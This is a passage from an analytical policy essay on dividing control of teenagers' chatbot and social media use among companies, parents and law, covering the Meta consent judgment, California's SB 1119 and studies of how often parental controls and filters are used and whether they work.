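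Defenders of parental control can answer that companies have conflicts of interest too, and that the law should not distrust all parents because some are abusive. Parental controls can also limit what a parent sees. ChatGPT's alerts leave out the transcript and, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, contain only the information needed to support the teenager's safety. The teenager has to agree to link accounts with the parent and can see which settings are on. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth wellbeing, presented the design partly as a way to respect teenagers' privacy. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms but considers that better than staying silent.

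Driscoll and colleagues suggest going further by making privacy the default and requiring a parent who wants to see more to state a purpose and a time limit. An alert would prompt a conversation with the child, and any extra access would end once the worry had passed. Nobody has yet shown that families would keep to such an agreement. The interviews suggest that most parents would value alerts, though the 13 who asked for transcripts might find them insufficient. One said the full exchange would reveal more about what the child was thinking.

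For most teenagers, alerts without transcripts seem a better compromise than full access, provided the alerts arrive. They give the teenager privacy from the parent but not from the company's reviewers. They can also put a teenager at risk. A teenager's ChatGPT account can be linked to only one guardian at a time, and if that guardian is violent, even a brief notice about self-harm could be dangerous. The teenager can't unlink the accounts secretly, because the guardian is notified of that too.

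OpenAI already lets adults choose a trusted contact whom it may notify about a serious suicide concern, but teenagers have no equivalent choice. Letting them name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help some teenagers who would be in danger if their linked guardian were alerted.

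## The case for dividing control between them

Under a third position, the deployer blocks the gravest harms in every setting and sets protective defaults for everything else, and guardians or institutions can adjust those defaults. Suppose the 14-year-old again asks how to get through a day without eating. No setting would let the chatbot coach a child in starving, and by default it would treat the question cautiously. A parent who knew the child was preparing for Ramadan could allow a franker conversation about fasting, while one who remembered an earlier eating disorder could ask for an alert.

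Deployers could fix a minimum set of protections and let guardians adjust the rest. This would protect children whose parents never open the settings and still leave room for families with unusual needs. How well it works depends on which protections are fixed and how far guardians can adjust the others.

### Who has the information

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, and Paul Resnick, who studies information systems, set out much of the underlying reasoning in *Zoning Speech on the Internet* (1999). They asked who should block material that some people may lawfully see and others, such as children, may not: the sender, the receiver, or an intermediary such as an internet provider.

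Whoever blocks material has to know what it is, what kind of person is asking for it, and which law applies. The publisher knows the material but usually not the visitor. The visitor's household knows the visitor but hasn't yet seen the material, and an intermediary starts out knowing little about either. A legislature can therefore make one party responsible and have another share what it knows. For example, publishers might label their pages for a filter at home to read, or a child's browser might signal to publishers that a child is using it.

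Labels are little use for a chatbot because it writes each answer on request, so the household has to give the deployer information about the child. An age signal provides a little of this information, and a guardian's settings can provide more. But the division between what families know and what deployers know is less clear than it was with websites. After months of conversation, a deployer may have better evidence of a teenager's state of mind than the parents do, as Adam Raine's case suggests.

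### Tightening only, or relaxing as well

Divided control comes in two versions. In a tighten-only system, a guardian can add restrictions to the deployer's default but can't remove any. In a two-way system, the guardian can also relax the default, down to the floor.

Imagine a single scale of strictness, with f for the floor, d for the default and g for the guardian's choice. The strictness s that the child gets is then:

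tighten-only: s = max(d, g)

two-way: s = max(f, g)

A guardian who chooses nothing gets the default in both a two-way system and a tighten-only one. Since the default is at least as strict as the floor, the two systems differ only when a guardian wants something looser than the default. If the default limit is two hours a day and there is no floor, a parent who wants one hour can set it in either system. A parent who wants three hours, perhaps because the child is ill at home and uses the chatbot for schoolwork, gets them in a two-way system but is held to two in a tighten-only one.

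The main argument for tighten-only settings is that they protect against mistakes and impostors. A parent who misunderstands a menu can't remove a protection. A teenager who poses as a parent gains no extra access, so the company has less need to check who the adult is.

One argument for letting guardians relax defaults as well as tighten them is that defaults sometimes block too much. A default that guardians can't relax is in effect a minimum restriction for every family, so when it wrongly blocks a conversation about contraception, no family can correct the error. A deployer can also set a stricter default if parents are able to relax it, because the families it fits badly can change it. That advantage shrinks if most parents never touch the settings. Finally, a parent who can't relax anything may let the child use an adult account, which removes all the protections for minors at once.

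Settings that can be loosened as well as tightened seem better for time limits, memory and notifications, where families have different and reasonable needs. Protections against sexual roleplay and encouragement of self-harm belong in a fixed minimum, because hardly any informed parent would want less protection and a mistake could be grave.

The single scale leaves out settings that look protective but expose the child. *Newsom signs California bill to limit ‘addictive’ social media feeds for kids* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that when California was considering a social media law in 2024, groups advocating for LGBTQ+ youth warned that parents with more control might choose settings that share sensitive information about their child. Alerts and transcripts carry the same risk. A good floor would therefore also limit what guardians can impose. For example, no parent should be able to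 stop a chatbot from giving a frightened child a helpline number.

### Where a guardian ranks in the models' own rules

AI companies already publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then those of developers (the business customers who build products on the model), then those of users. A user can change only what the higher levels leave open. In the Under-18 Principles, added in December 2025, OpenAI asks the model to put a teenager's safety ahead of other goals and to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help.

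Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) uses a similar order of trust: Anthropic, then business customers, then users. The order is not strict. A business can restrict what Claude does for its users but can't direct Claude to work against them, and Claude should still point someone to emergency services when a life is at risk. Claude should also examine a request to unlock a behaviour more closely than a request to be more careful, the same asymmetry as in tighten-only settings.

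Neither document ranks a guardian's instructions above a child's, though a parent may be someone a troubled teenager could turn to. If a mother typed a rule into her son's chat, the model would normally treat it as coming from the user, and her son could try to withdraw it in the next message. Her rule becomes binding only when the deployer makes it a setting and enforces it over her son's messages. A school that builds its own tutoring app is better placed, because it can write instructions as a business customer.

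Guardians therefore have only the powers that deployers build for them. In 2026 a court judgment and a California law began to specify some of the powers that deployers must provide.

### The Meta consent judgment

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by young people. The resulting judgment is about social networks, but it is a detailed example of divided control that a court can enforce. The main terms for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy group.

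| Measure | Starting position | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Image filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Banned | Nobody |
| Limit of two hours a day | On | Only a parent can lift it |
| Block from midnight to 6 a.m. | On | Only a parent can lift it |
| Feed not personalised by an algorithm | Off | The teenager can choose it, or a parent can require it |
| Autoplay switched off | Off | The teenager can choose it, or a parent can require it |

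The ban on filters is a floor, and the time limits are locked defaults. For the feed and autoplay, parents can only add protection. Meta must also mute notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. The California Attorney General says Meta is banned from showing like counts to minors, while EPIC says the counts are hidden by default, which would be a weaker protection.

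Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on the day of the settlement, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). That gave Meta six months, until late February 2027, to make the product changes, and started a ten-year schedule of payments worth up to $17.2 billion. EPIC notes that roughly 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments of their own. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block expands to cover 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube join. Meta would gain commercially from that, but a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can indeed open another app.

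An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with broad access to information and the right to take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Parents can see whether a time limit works on their child's phone but not how well Meta detects minors, so if control is divided, someone else has to check the detection.

New Mexico had sued Meta separately and won. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law, and the penalties and a later court award came to about $942 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, welcomed the national settlement as progress but told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that it lacked protections his state had secured in court. These included better protection from adults who target children in private messages, and an outright ban on romantic or sexualised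 conversations between minors and AI chatbots. The missing ban is a serious gap, because a two-hour limit reduces how long a child talks to Meta's chatbot but doesn't restrict what the chatbot writes in that time.

Other critics disagreed about how much the settlement should leave to parents. Fairplay, a child advocacy group, called it "too focused on offering parents tools rather than restricting harmful features". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, liked the added choice for families but objected that the settlement restricts all minors regardless of their needs and requires age checks for every user.

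Fairplay's criticism seems right about the feed, where a child gets the non-personalised version only if the child or a parent asks for it. EPIC makes the same point, and adds that much of the settlement requires Meta to deliver features it already claimed to offer. The criticism applies less well to the time limits, which take effect even if the parent does nothing.

### California's SB 1119

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Its short title, Adam's Law, honours Adam Raine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that Common Sense Media, the sponsor of the vetoed AB 1064, joined OpenAI early in 2026 to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. The two dropped the proposal after other child-safety and civil society groups criticised both its content and the attempt to bypass the legislature. Legislators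 then built SB 1119 partly on the measure's framework. California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) described the aims as protecting children from harm and giving parents proper tools to do so themselves.

The full text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, starts by letting a company choose between determining each user's age, relying mainly on an age bracket that the phone or app store supplies, and giving everybody the protections meant for children. Under the second option, the company does not have to check every adult's age, but an adult would keep the children's time limits until the company actually knew that the user was not a child.

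A company that lets children use its chatbot must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct by the chatbot. These include encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating, expressing romantic interest in the child, claiming to be conscious, and flattering the child excessively. They also include discouraging the child from raising health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, and encouraging the child to get round parental controls. Parents cannot waive these duties, so they are the law's minimum protections. Companies can meet a "reasonable measures" standard, unlike the standard in AB 1064.

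The rule that a chatbot must not encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support is harder to justify as a floor, because some parents in the Pew survey were comfortable with that kind of use. Companies could comply by offering support while also pointing the child to other people. But a cautious company might end such conversations early, and a parent who disagreed would have no setting to change.

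Above the floor, the law creates four locked defaults:

- the chatbot does not use memories of earlier conversations;
- it sends no push notifications;
- a single session lasts at most one hour;
- total use lasts at most two hours a day.

The rule on memory is looser for users aged 16 and 17, who may have it on by default if the company prevents it from weakening the other safeguards. A parent with a linked account can adjust all four settings. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. Parents must also be able to block a child under 16 from using the chatbot, but the law doesn't guarantee them that power over older teenagers. It also doesn't require the transcripts that the federal CHATBOT Act would give parents.

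The law gives schools no comparable role. Only a parent or legal guardian can change the defaults, and the exemption for education covers colleges and universities. If a school offered its pupils a chatbot that met the definition of a companion, the school could not lift the two-hour limit for a long project.

Legislators reduced what parents would learn about their children's use. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July required prompt notice to a parent when a child changed or disabled a parental control, and notice within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of serious harm. The final law doesn't require notice of a disabled control. Such notice is less necessary because the child can't change the four defaults, but a parent who has set a stricter limit may still need it. If the child can unlink the accounts, the limit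 may return to two hours, and the law doesn't require anyone to tell the parent. OpenAI already notifies parents voluntarily in that case.

The duty to warn parents of danger is also narrower. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about any notice. This partly addresses the worry about violent homes, although a company will often have little evidence about how a parent would react. Under a separate duty, a company that learns a child has died or seriously self-harmed in connection with the conversations must notify a parent if practicable. This duty has no explicit exception for a dangerous home.

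The bill also lost a broader duty on companies. According to CalMatters, an earlier version required a company to ensure that its chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of specified harms to minors. Without that duty, companies will find it easier to know what compliance means, but a new kind of harm could fall outside the list. Companies must still assess foreseeable risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and take reasonable steps against those they find.

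### Who takes the blame

The most common worry about divided control is that each side can blame the other. A company can argue that the parent relaxed the limit, and the parent can answer that the company offered the option as safe. For example, in its November 2025 response to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and pointed to terms of use that required minors to have a parent's consent.

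Legislators can reduce this problem by assigning each protection to one party instead of making both responsible for the child's safety in general. Under SB 1119, a parent who allows four hours a day changes only the time limit. The company must still take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

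Some disputes will remain. If safeguards weaken in long conversations and a parent has removed the session limit, both may have contributed to the harm. A court would need to know what the company told the parent about that risk, and would need a record of who changed which setting and when. SB 1119 requires companies to preserve, for at least three years, certain conversations that indicate serious self-harm, but it doesn't expressly require them to keep a record of settings changes.

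Companies also have a reason to encourage parents to relax the limits, because more use can mean more revenue. The law requires them to promote parental controls through reminders and tutorials, and they could easily use a reminder to suggest giving the child more time. SB 1119 forbids "dark patterns" in these controls, meaning designs that substantially impair a user's ability to choose freely, but a plain message offering a longer limit might still be lawful. Regulators could check whether prompts lead parents to relax limits by comparing how often parents tighten and relax each setting after seeing one.

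### Too many settings

Another objection is that parents will not manage all this. A household with two teenagers who each use three services could have six linked accounts, each with its own settings. Parents would have to learn what "memory" means in a chatbot and decide whether switching it off makes their child safer or just makes the homework help worse. Busier parents would presumably adjust fewer settings.

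The main reply is locked defaults, which keep the time limits and the floor in place even if a parent does nothing. Common rules could also help parents by giving every companion chatbot the same four settings with the same starting values. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, says large technology firms support such laws because protections cost money and companies generally prefer all competitors to face the same requirements (Parsons, 2026, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*).

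SB 1119 also requires companies to test whether representative groups of parents and children can find and use the controls. The first tests are due by 1 January 2028, six months after the defaults take effect, but the law sets no pass mark. Families can't sue over a confusing menu, because their right to damages doesn't cover the interface rules. Legislators could strengthen the testing requirement by, for example, requiring that nine in ten parents in a test change the time limit within two minutes.

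The defaults are less helpful to a family that needs different settings. If a parent can't find the right menu, the child keeps restrictions that may be wrong for them, even though the law provides a way to change the settings.

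## How many families switch controls on, and what defaults change

How much the defaults matter depends on how many parents ever open the settings. Social network companies can count this, and the counts that have become public are mostly a few per cent or less. Surveys of parents give much higher figures, partly because parents are describing something other than opening the settings.

### What companies recorded

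At a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in January 2024, a senator asked the heads of five social media companies how widely their parental controls were used. Evan Spiegel, chief executive of Snap, said that about 200,000 parents used Family Center, which links a parent's Snapchat account to a teenager's, and that about 400,000 teenagers had linked accounts. He put the number of teenage users in the United States at about 20 million, according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. If every linked teenager was American, uptake was 2%.

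A month later, Spiegel (2024) repeated the number of linked accounts in *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, but this time gave a worldwide total of 60 million users aged 13 to 17 on an average day. That makes uptake about 0.7%. He didn't say where the linked teenagers lived, so American uptake could be at most 2%.

Jason Citron, then head of the chat service Discord, told the hearing that every user who opened the app had seen an alert about its own Family Center. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record*, Citron (2024) reported that 15,000 parents were connected to 15,500 users under 18 on 2 February 2024, roughly half a year after the launch. He withheld the total number of minors on Discord but disclosed that about 278,000 American users under 18 had changed a default privacy setting during 2023. Discord therefore had at least that many minors, so fewer than 6% were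 linked to a parent, and probably far fewer.

In its answers to the committee, TikTok (2024) declined to give a number. Meta (2024) instead reported that over 90% of the American parents and teenagers who used supervision on Instagram or Facebook were still using it 30 days later. That figure is the share of adopters who stay, so it could be true even if very few families had ever signed up.

The *Washington Post* had a better figure from unnamed people familiar with the matter. As Social Media Today quotes the report, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision on at the end of 2022, and only a single-digit percentage of the parents involved had adjusted a setting. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed a setting.

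The true share may have been much lower than 10%. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) collects internal company figures from American lawsuits against Meta and TikTok. One expert cites statements from Meta that 0.38% of young Instagram users in the United States were enrolled in supervision on 24 March 2025. For Facebook, the figure was 0.15% of minors. The plaintiffs and their experts chose which documents to quote, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence. But selective quotation could mislead more easily about motives than about a count of enrolled accounts.

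### What parents told surveys

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, commissioned the research firm Ipsos to survey 1,000 American parents of children aged 10 to 17 in early 2025. The institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports that 51% of parents said they used parental controls on tablets and 47% on smartphones. Use was lower on other devices, down to 35% on games consoles. The institute called these rates low.

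Ipsos' *Aura Parental Controls Survey* (2023), an earlier poll sponsored by a family-safety software company, covered apps instead of devices. Among parents whose children used apps such as Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, 29% said they used the parental controls on them. The figure for video streaming was 50%.

| Where the figure comes from | Control | Share using it | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
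| Company record | Snapchat linked accounts, early 2024 | At most 2% | Teenage users in the US |
| Company record | Discord linked accounts, February 2024 | Below 6% | Users under 18 |
| Company record, through unnamed insiders | Instagram supervision, end of 2022 | Below 10% | Teenage users |
| Company record, through court filings | Instagram supervision, March 2025 | 0.38% | Young users in the US |
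| Parents' answers | Controls on photo and video apps, 2023 | 29% | Parents of children using them |
| Parents' answers | Controls on smartphones, 2025 | 47% | Parents of children aged 10 to 17 |
| Parents' answers | Controls on tablets, 2025 | 51% | Parents of children aged 10 to 17 |
| Parents' answers | Controls on games consoles, 2025 | 35% | Parents of children aged 10 to 17 |

Much of the gap probably comes from counting different things. A mother who has set a tablet to ask her before it installs an app can truthfully tell a survey she uses parental controls. Snap counts her only if she has also opened a Snapchat account, found Family Center and persuaded her son to accept the link. The surveys also included parents of children under 13, whom Snapchat and Discord don't admit, and those parents are presumably more willing to set controls.

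Some parents also seem to be mistaken about the controls they use. In the Aura poll, 23% of parents whose children used apps such as Twitter said they used the apps' parental controls, though only 107 parents answered that question. Five months later Linda Yaccarino, who ran Twitter after it became X, told the Senate hearing that the company had "just begun to talk about" adding parental controls. A few parents may have meant Threads, Meta's new rival to Twitter. The others may have been thinking of a private account or a phone setting, or may have given the answer they thought a careful parent would give.

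Company records are therefore a better guide than surveys to whether parents will use an app's own controls. The surveys are more useful for phone and tablet settings, where actual use is probably no higher than they report.

No figure for linked accounts on ChatGPT or any other AI chatbot appears to be public. OpenAI does release other data about teenagers, and said in October 2026 that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). As on Snapchat, a parent has to act and the teenager has to agree before their accounts are linked, so uptake of a few per cent would be unsurprising. The automatic protections in OpenAI's teen version work without linking, but quiet hours and alerts to parents require it.

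### Four British broadband companies

British internet providers ran something close to a comparison of defaults for one kind of control. In July 2013 the four largest agreed with the government to offer every customer a network-level filter. According to SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* (2014), which summarises findings from the communications regulator, new customers faced an "unavoidable choice" about filtering during set-up. The box for filtering was already ticked, so anybody who clicked straight through got the filter.

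Most people unticked the box for adult content filters. The first column of figures below comes from ISPreview's *UK ISP Adult Internet Website Blocking Report Finds Limited Take-up* (2014) and the second from ISPreview's *UK Home Broadband ISP Users Shun Adult Internet Content Filters* (2015). Both report Ofcom's data.

| Provider | New customers with the filter on, 2014 | All customers with the filter on, June 2015 |
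|---|---|---|
| BT | 5% | 6% |
| Virgin Media | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| TalkTalk | 36% | 14% |
| Sky | 8% | 30–40% |

By 2015 the providers had also asked their existing customers the question. Sky, unlike the others, eventually switched the filter on for customers who did not answer. Its spokesperson said the automatic setting was "the safest one for all". The account holder could still turn the filter off at any time.

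Households were not randomly assigned to providers, so this is not a clean experiment. TalkTalk had offered its filter for years, and 20% of its customers used it before the compulsory question was introduced, so it may have attracted families who wanted one. Its rise to 36% among new customers coincided with a good deal of publicity. Virgin Media launched late and at first asked only about a third of new customers, which partly explains its low figure for 2014. The two columns also cover different groups. New customers had to answer before they could finish their order, while existing customers could easily mistake the message for junk.

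These differences could explain why TalkTalk was ahead of BT, but they are less likely to explain Sky's rise from 8% of new customers to at least 30% of all customers in about a year, when the other three were between 6% and 14%. Sky's policy of treating silence as consent probably accounts for most of that rise. The policy also means that Sky's figure includes some households that never noticed the filter and some that had no children.

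BT's filter was nominally on by default, but new customers had to look at the ticked box, and 95% of them rejected it. Even at Sky, 60 to 70% of customers did not have the filter on, either because they had turned it off or because Sky had not yet reached them. Adults who wanted an unfiltered connection had a strong reason to turn the filter off, because the same switch controlled the whole household's internet. They have no such reason to turn off a protection that applies only to a child's own account.

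The British figures also help to explain the gap between surveys and records. In the same year, 26% of parents of children aged 5 to 15 told Ofcom that they used their provider's filter. The providers' figures, such as BT's 6%, were shares of all their customers. If one customer in three had a child of that age, and nobody else used the filter, 26% of parents would come to about 9% of customers.

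### Break reminders

Instagram introduced Take a Break in 2021. It prompts users to stop after they have been in the app for a while, and at first they had to switch it on themselves. Internal documents that the plaintiffs quote show that Meta expected 99% of teenagers not to use it and no overall effect on time spent or revenue. Chapman and Steinberg report that 0.4% of teenagers turned it on, which is close to Meta's forecast.

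A former Meta data scientist testified to an even lower range, 0.165% to 0.2%, according to Android Authority's *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (2026), published the day before Meta settled with the states. Meta's lawyers replied that such fractions still amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. In 2024 Meta had told senators that over 80% of American teenagers who adopted Take a Break were still using it after 30 days. Both statements can be true, because the 80% covers only teenagers who switched the reminder on. If perhaps 20 to 40 out of 10,000 did so and 80% of them kept it, 16 to 32 still had it a month later.

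Meta has since turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers' accounts. That presumably raised its reach from a fraction of 1% to nearly every teenager whose age Meta knows, but there seem to be no public figures for how many have kept it on or how many put the phone down when it appears.

Other settings suggest that most will keep it. Meta told the senators that 99% of teenagers it had placed on the stricter setting for sensitive content were still on it a year later. TikTok gives users under 18 a 60-minute daily limit by default, but they have to switch on reminders to take a break or go to sleep. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77 to 91% of TikTok users had the daily limit, about 1.5% had break reminders and 0.7 to 1.8% had sleep reminders. People may prefer daily limits, but preference alone is unlikely to explain a roughly fiftyfold difference.

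Even with TikTok's one-hour limit switched on, a teenager can enter a passcode when the hour is up and keep watching. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, TikTok's own experiments found that its screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends. Another filing quotes a senior TikTok executive as willing to accept a 5% drop in time spent among minors and heavy users. For the heaviest tenth of teenagers, who used the app for at least four hours a day, 5% is about 12 minutes.

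A company that picks its own defaults can therefore choose ones that apply to everybody but change little. This is a reason for somebody else to set the important ones, as the Meta consent judgment does with its two-hour limit. Few families have switched on optional settings in the past, so few will probably ask for the judgment's non-personalised feed.

### Why parents leave controls off

The Aura poll asked 381 parents why they did not use some of the available controls, and they could give several reasons. Sixty per cent said they trusted their children to make good decisions. Twenty-nine per cent hadn't known the controls existed, 13% thought they were ineffective, 9% found them difficult to set up and 8% trusted the services to be safe.

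British parents gave similar answers to Ofcom in 2015. Among parents of children aged 5 to 15 who didn't use filters, about half preferred to talk to their children or supervise them in other ways, four in ten trusted the child to be sensible, and about two in ten said an adult was always present.

Companies and regulators tend to respond to low uptake with advertising and simpler menus, which address only some of these reasons. If every parent in the Aura poll who was unaware of the controls or found them difficult began using them, at least 62% of the current non-users would still not use them. Discord's alert to every user is an example of how little publicity can achieve, although its Family Center was still new when Citron gave his figures.

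Some parents who decline to switch controls on are judging what their own child needs, as advocates of family control want them to. A father who talks to his 16-year-old every evening and doesn't want to monitor her isn't failing to protect her. Low uptake is better evidence against a policy that relies on parental controls than against the parents. Other parents may not realise how much they are trusting their children with, since children in the Family Online Safety Institute's survey reported far more online activity than their parents suspected.

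Companies can also make controls tedious to use. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust TikTok's time settings, and the school districts suing Meta say it made families go through several steps to set up supervision. In TikTok's internal surveys, between 20% and 59% of users said they wanted more tools for managing their time, yet hardly any switched on the optional ones that existed. This suggests that not wanting controls isn't the only reason people leave them off.

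### How good an optional control would have to be

Low uptake would matter less if an optional control worked much better than a default. For example, if 10,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 200 of them would come to some harm without any control, a default that covers everyone and prevents 5% of the harm would protect 10 teenagers. An optional control used by 10% of families would cover 1,000 teenagers, 20 of whom would otherwise come to harm. To protect 10 teenagers too, it would have to prevent 50% of the harm among those it covers, ten times the default's rate.

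More generally, let r be the share of children whom the default reaches and u the uptake of the optional control. Let d and c be the fractions of harm that the default and the optional control prevent among the children who have them. The two do equally well when

u × c = r × d, or c = (r / u) × d

An optional control with 10% uptake can't beat a universal default that prevents more than 10% of the harm, even if the control works perfectly. At Snapchat's 2% uptake, an optional control has to be 50 times as effective as the default to match it, and at the 0.38% in the Instagram filing, about 260 times.

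The calculation assumes that children whose families switch the control on are at average risk. If they were twice as likely as others to come to harm, perhaps because their parents had noticed a problem, the optional control would need to be only five times as effective. If they were half as likely, it would need to be twenty times as effective, which in this example means preventing all the harm. The Family Online Safety Institute found that parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to have controls installed. The controls may have reduced the screen time, but the strictest parents may also be the ones who both limit screen time and install controls. If so, optional controls mostly reach children who are already closely supervised.

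The default may also miss some children. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told senators that default settings for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. His written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, add that Meta lacked reliable data on age. If a deployer recognises only eight in ten of its teenage users, r falls to 0.8, and the optional control in the first example has to be eight times as effective, rather than ten. The formula also leaves out the harm of restricting children wrongly, which a default can do to every child it reaches and an optional control only to children whose parents chose it.

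A deployer can combine defaults with family controls for time limits or content settings, but not for alerts, because a default can't supply a parent's contact details. If 2% of teenagers had a linked guardian, and those in distress were as likely as the rest to have one, a chatbot could alert the families of 2 in every 100 teenagers in crisis. The other 98 would depend on the chatbot's replies and on whether they called the helpline it suggested.

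## Whether household filters and supervision reduce harm

An optional control that reaches few families could still be worth having if it worked very well for those families. Researchers have hardly begun to test this for chatbots, but they have studied web filters and other parental controls for about two decades, mostly by asking parents what they use and children what they have seen. The results are mixed, and the best-known studies found little or no benefit, though they are weaker evidence against filters than their conclusions suggest.

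### Seven bad experiences

*Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (2017), by Przybylski and Nash of the University of Oxford, analysed interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a caregiver of each. The interviews took place in the families' homes between April and June 2015, as part of a survey for Ofcom. The caregivers said whether they used their broadband provider's filter, though almost a quarter didn't know. The children said which of seven bad experiences they had had online in the past year.

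| Experience in the past year | Homes without a filter, of 264 | Homes with a filter, of 108 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sexual content that made them uncomfortable | 5 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Saw or received something scary or troubling | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| A stranger contacted them | 21 | 13 | 0.22 |
| Felt pressure to send photos or information | 3 | 5 | 0.035 |
| Someone used their password to get at their information | 14 | 3 | 0.29 |
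| Lost money to a cheat | 3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Any of the seven | 38 | 24 | 0.066 |

The table leaves out the seventh experience, impersonation, because its published counts repeat the totals in the last row, apparently by mistake.

Przybylski and Nash expected to find fewer bad experiences in homes with filters. They ran a chi-square test on each row, which compares the observed counts with those expected if filters and bad experiences were unrelated. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no link, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Only one row is significant, and it shows the opposite of what they expected, with children in homes with filters more often feeling pressure to send photos or information. That result is based on eight children, and with this many tests one false positive would not be surprising. Overall, 22% of children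 in homes with filters had a bad experience, against 14% in the others.

The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. For sexual content, the data fitted "no link" almost six times as well as "some link". For bad experiences overall, the ratio was only 1.4, which is equivocal by the researchers' own rules. They still concluded that they had "convincing evidence" that filters did not work in their sample.

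That conclusion is too strong for uncomfortable sexual content, the one outcome that filters are mainly designed to prevent, because only ten children reported any. Even if the filters had worked perfectly and none of the 108 children with one had seen such content, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.15, which is not significant. Blocking websites could also do little about most of the other experiences, such as a stolen password or a message from a stranger.

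### How many homes to protect one child

A year later, Przybylski and Nash's *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) focused on sexual images and used larger samples. The first came from a 2010 survey of 25 countries, nearly all in the European Union, with usable answers from 13,176 children aged 11 to 16 and their caregivers. The children wrote their answers on paper and sealed them in an envelope.

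The researchers then ran a follow-up with 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and their caregivers. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which stops researchers from picking a test afterwards because it suits them. The European children answered about the past year and the British teenagers about the past six months. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

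| Images or video the child had seen | Europe 2010, no filter | Europe 2010, filter | Homes needed to spare one child | Britain 2018, no filter | Britain 2018, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone naked | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| Someone's "private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 | 26.1% | 25.8% |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 | 20.4% | 22.5% |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 | 7.0% | 13.6% |
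| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 | 39.1% | 39.4% |

The middle column borrows a measure from medicine, the number needed to treat. It is the number of patients a doctor has to treat for one more of them to benefit. If p₀ is the risk without the treatment and p₁ the risk with it, then

number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

The difference p₀ − p₁ is called the absolute risk reduction. For nudity it was 5.7 percentage points, so about 17 homes would need a filter for one more child to avoid such images during the year. For violent sex it was only 1.3 points, so about 77 homes would need one. Przybylski and Nash report these two numbers of homes as the ends of their range. All of these figures assume that the filters caused the difference.

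The study's threshold for a practically useful filter was fewer than ten homes needing one to protect one child, which means a reduction of more than ten percentage points. No filter could have met that standard for violent sex, because only 3.7% of children without a filter had seen such images, so even a perfect filter would have been needed in 27 homes to protect one child. Whether 17 homes is a lot also depends on the burden the filter places on each home. A doctor would hesitate to operate on 17 people to help one, but a free filter that takes two minutes to set up and rarely blocks anything useful might well be worth installing.

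The most quoted figure from this research is that factors other than filters accounted for more than 99.5% of whether a child saw sexual material. The figure appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's own announcement, *Parental controls ineffective at preventing teens from seeing pornography, new research finds* (2018). It comes from the effect size in the European data, which was at most 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Squaring that gives 0.0048, which means filter use accounted for at most about 0.48% of the variation in exposure.

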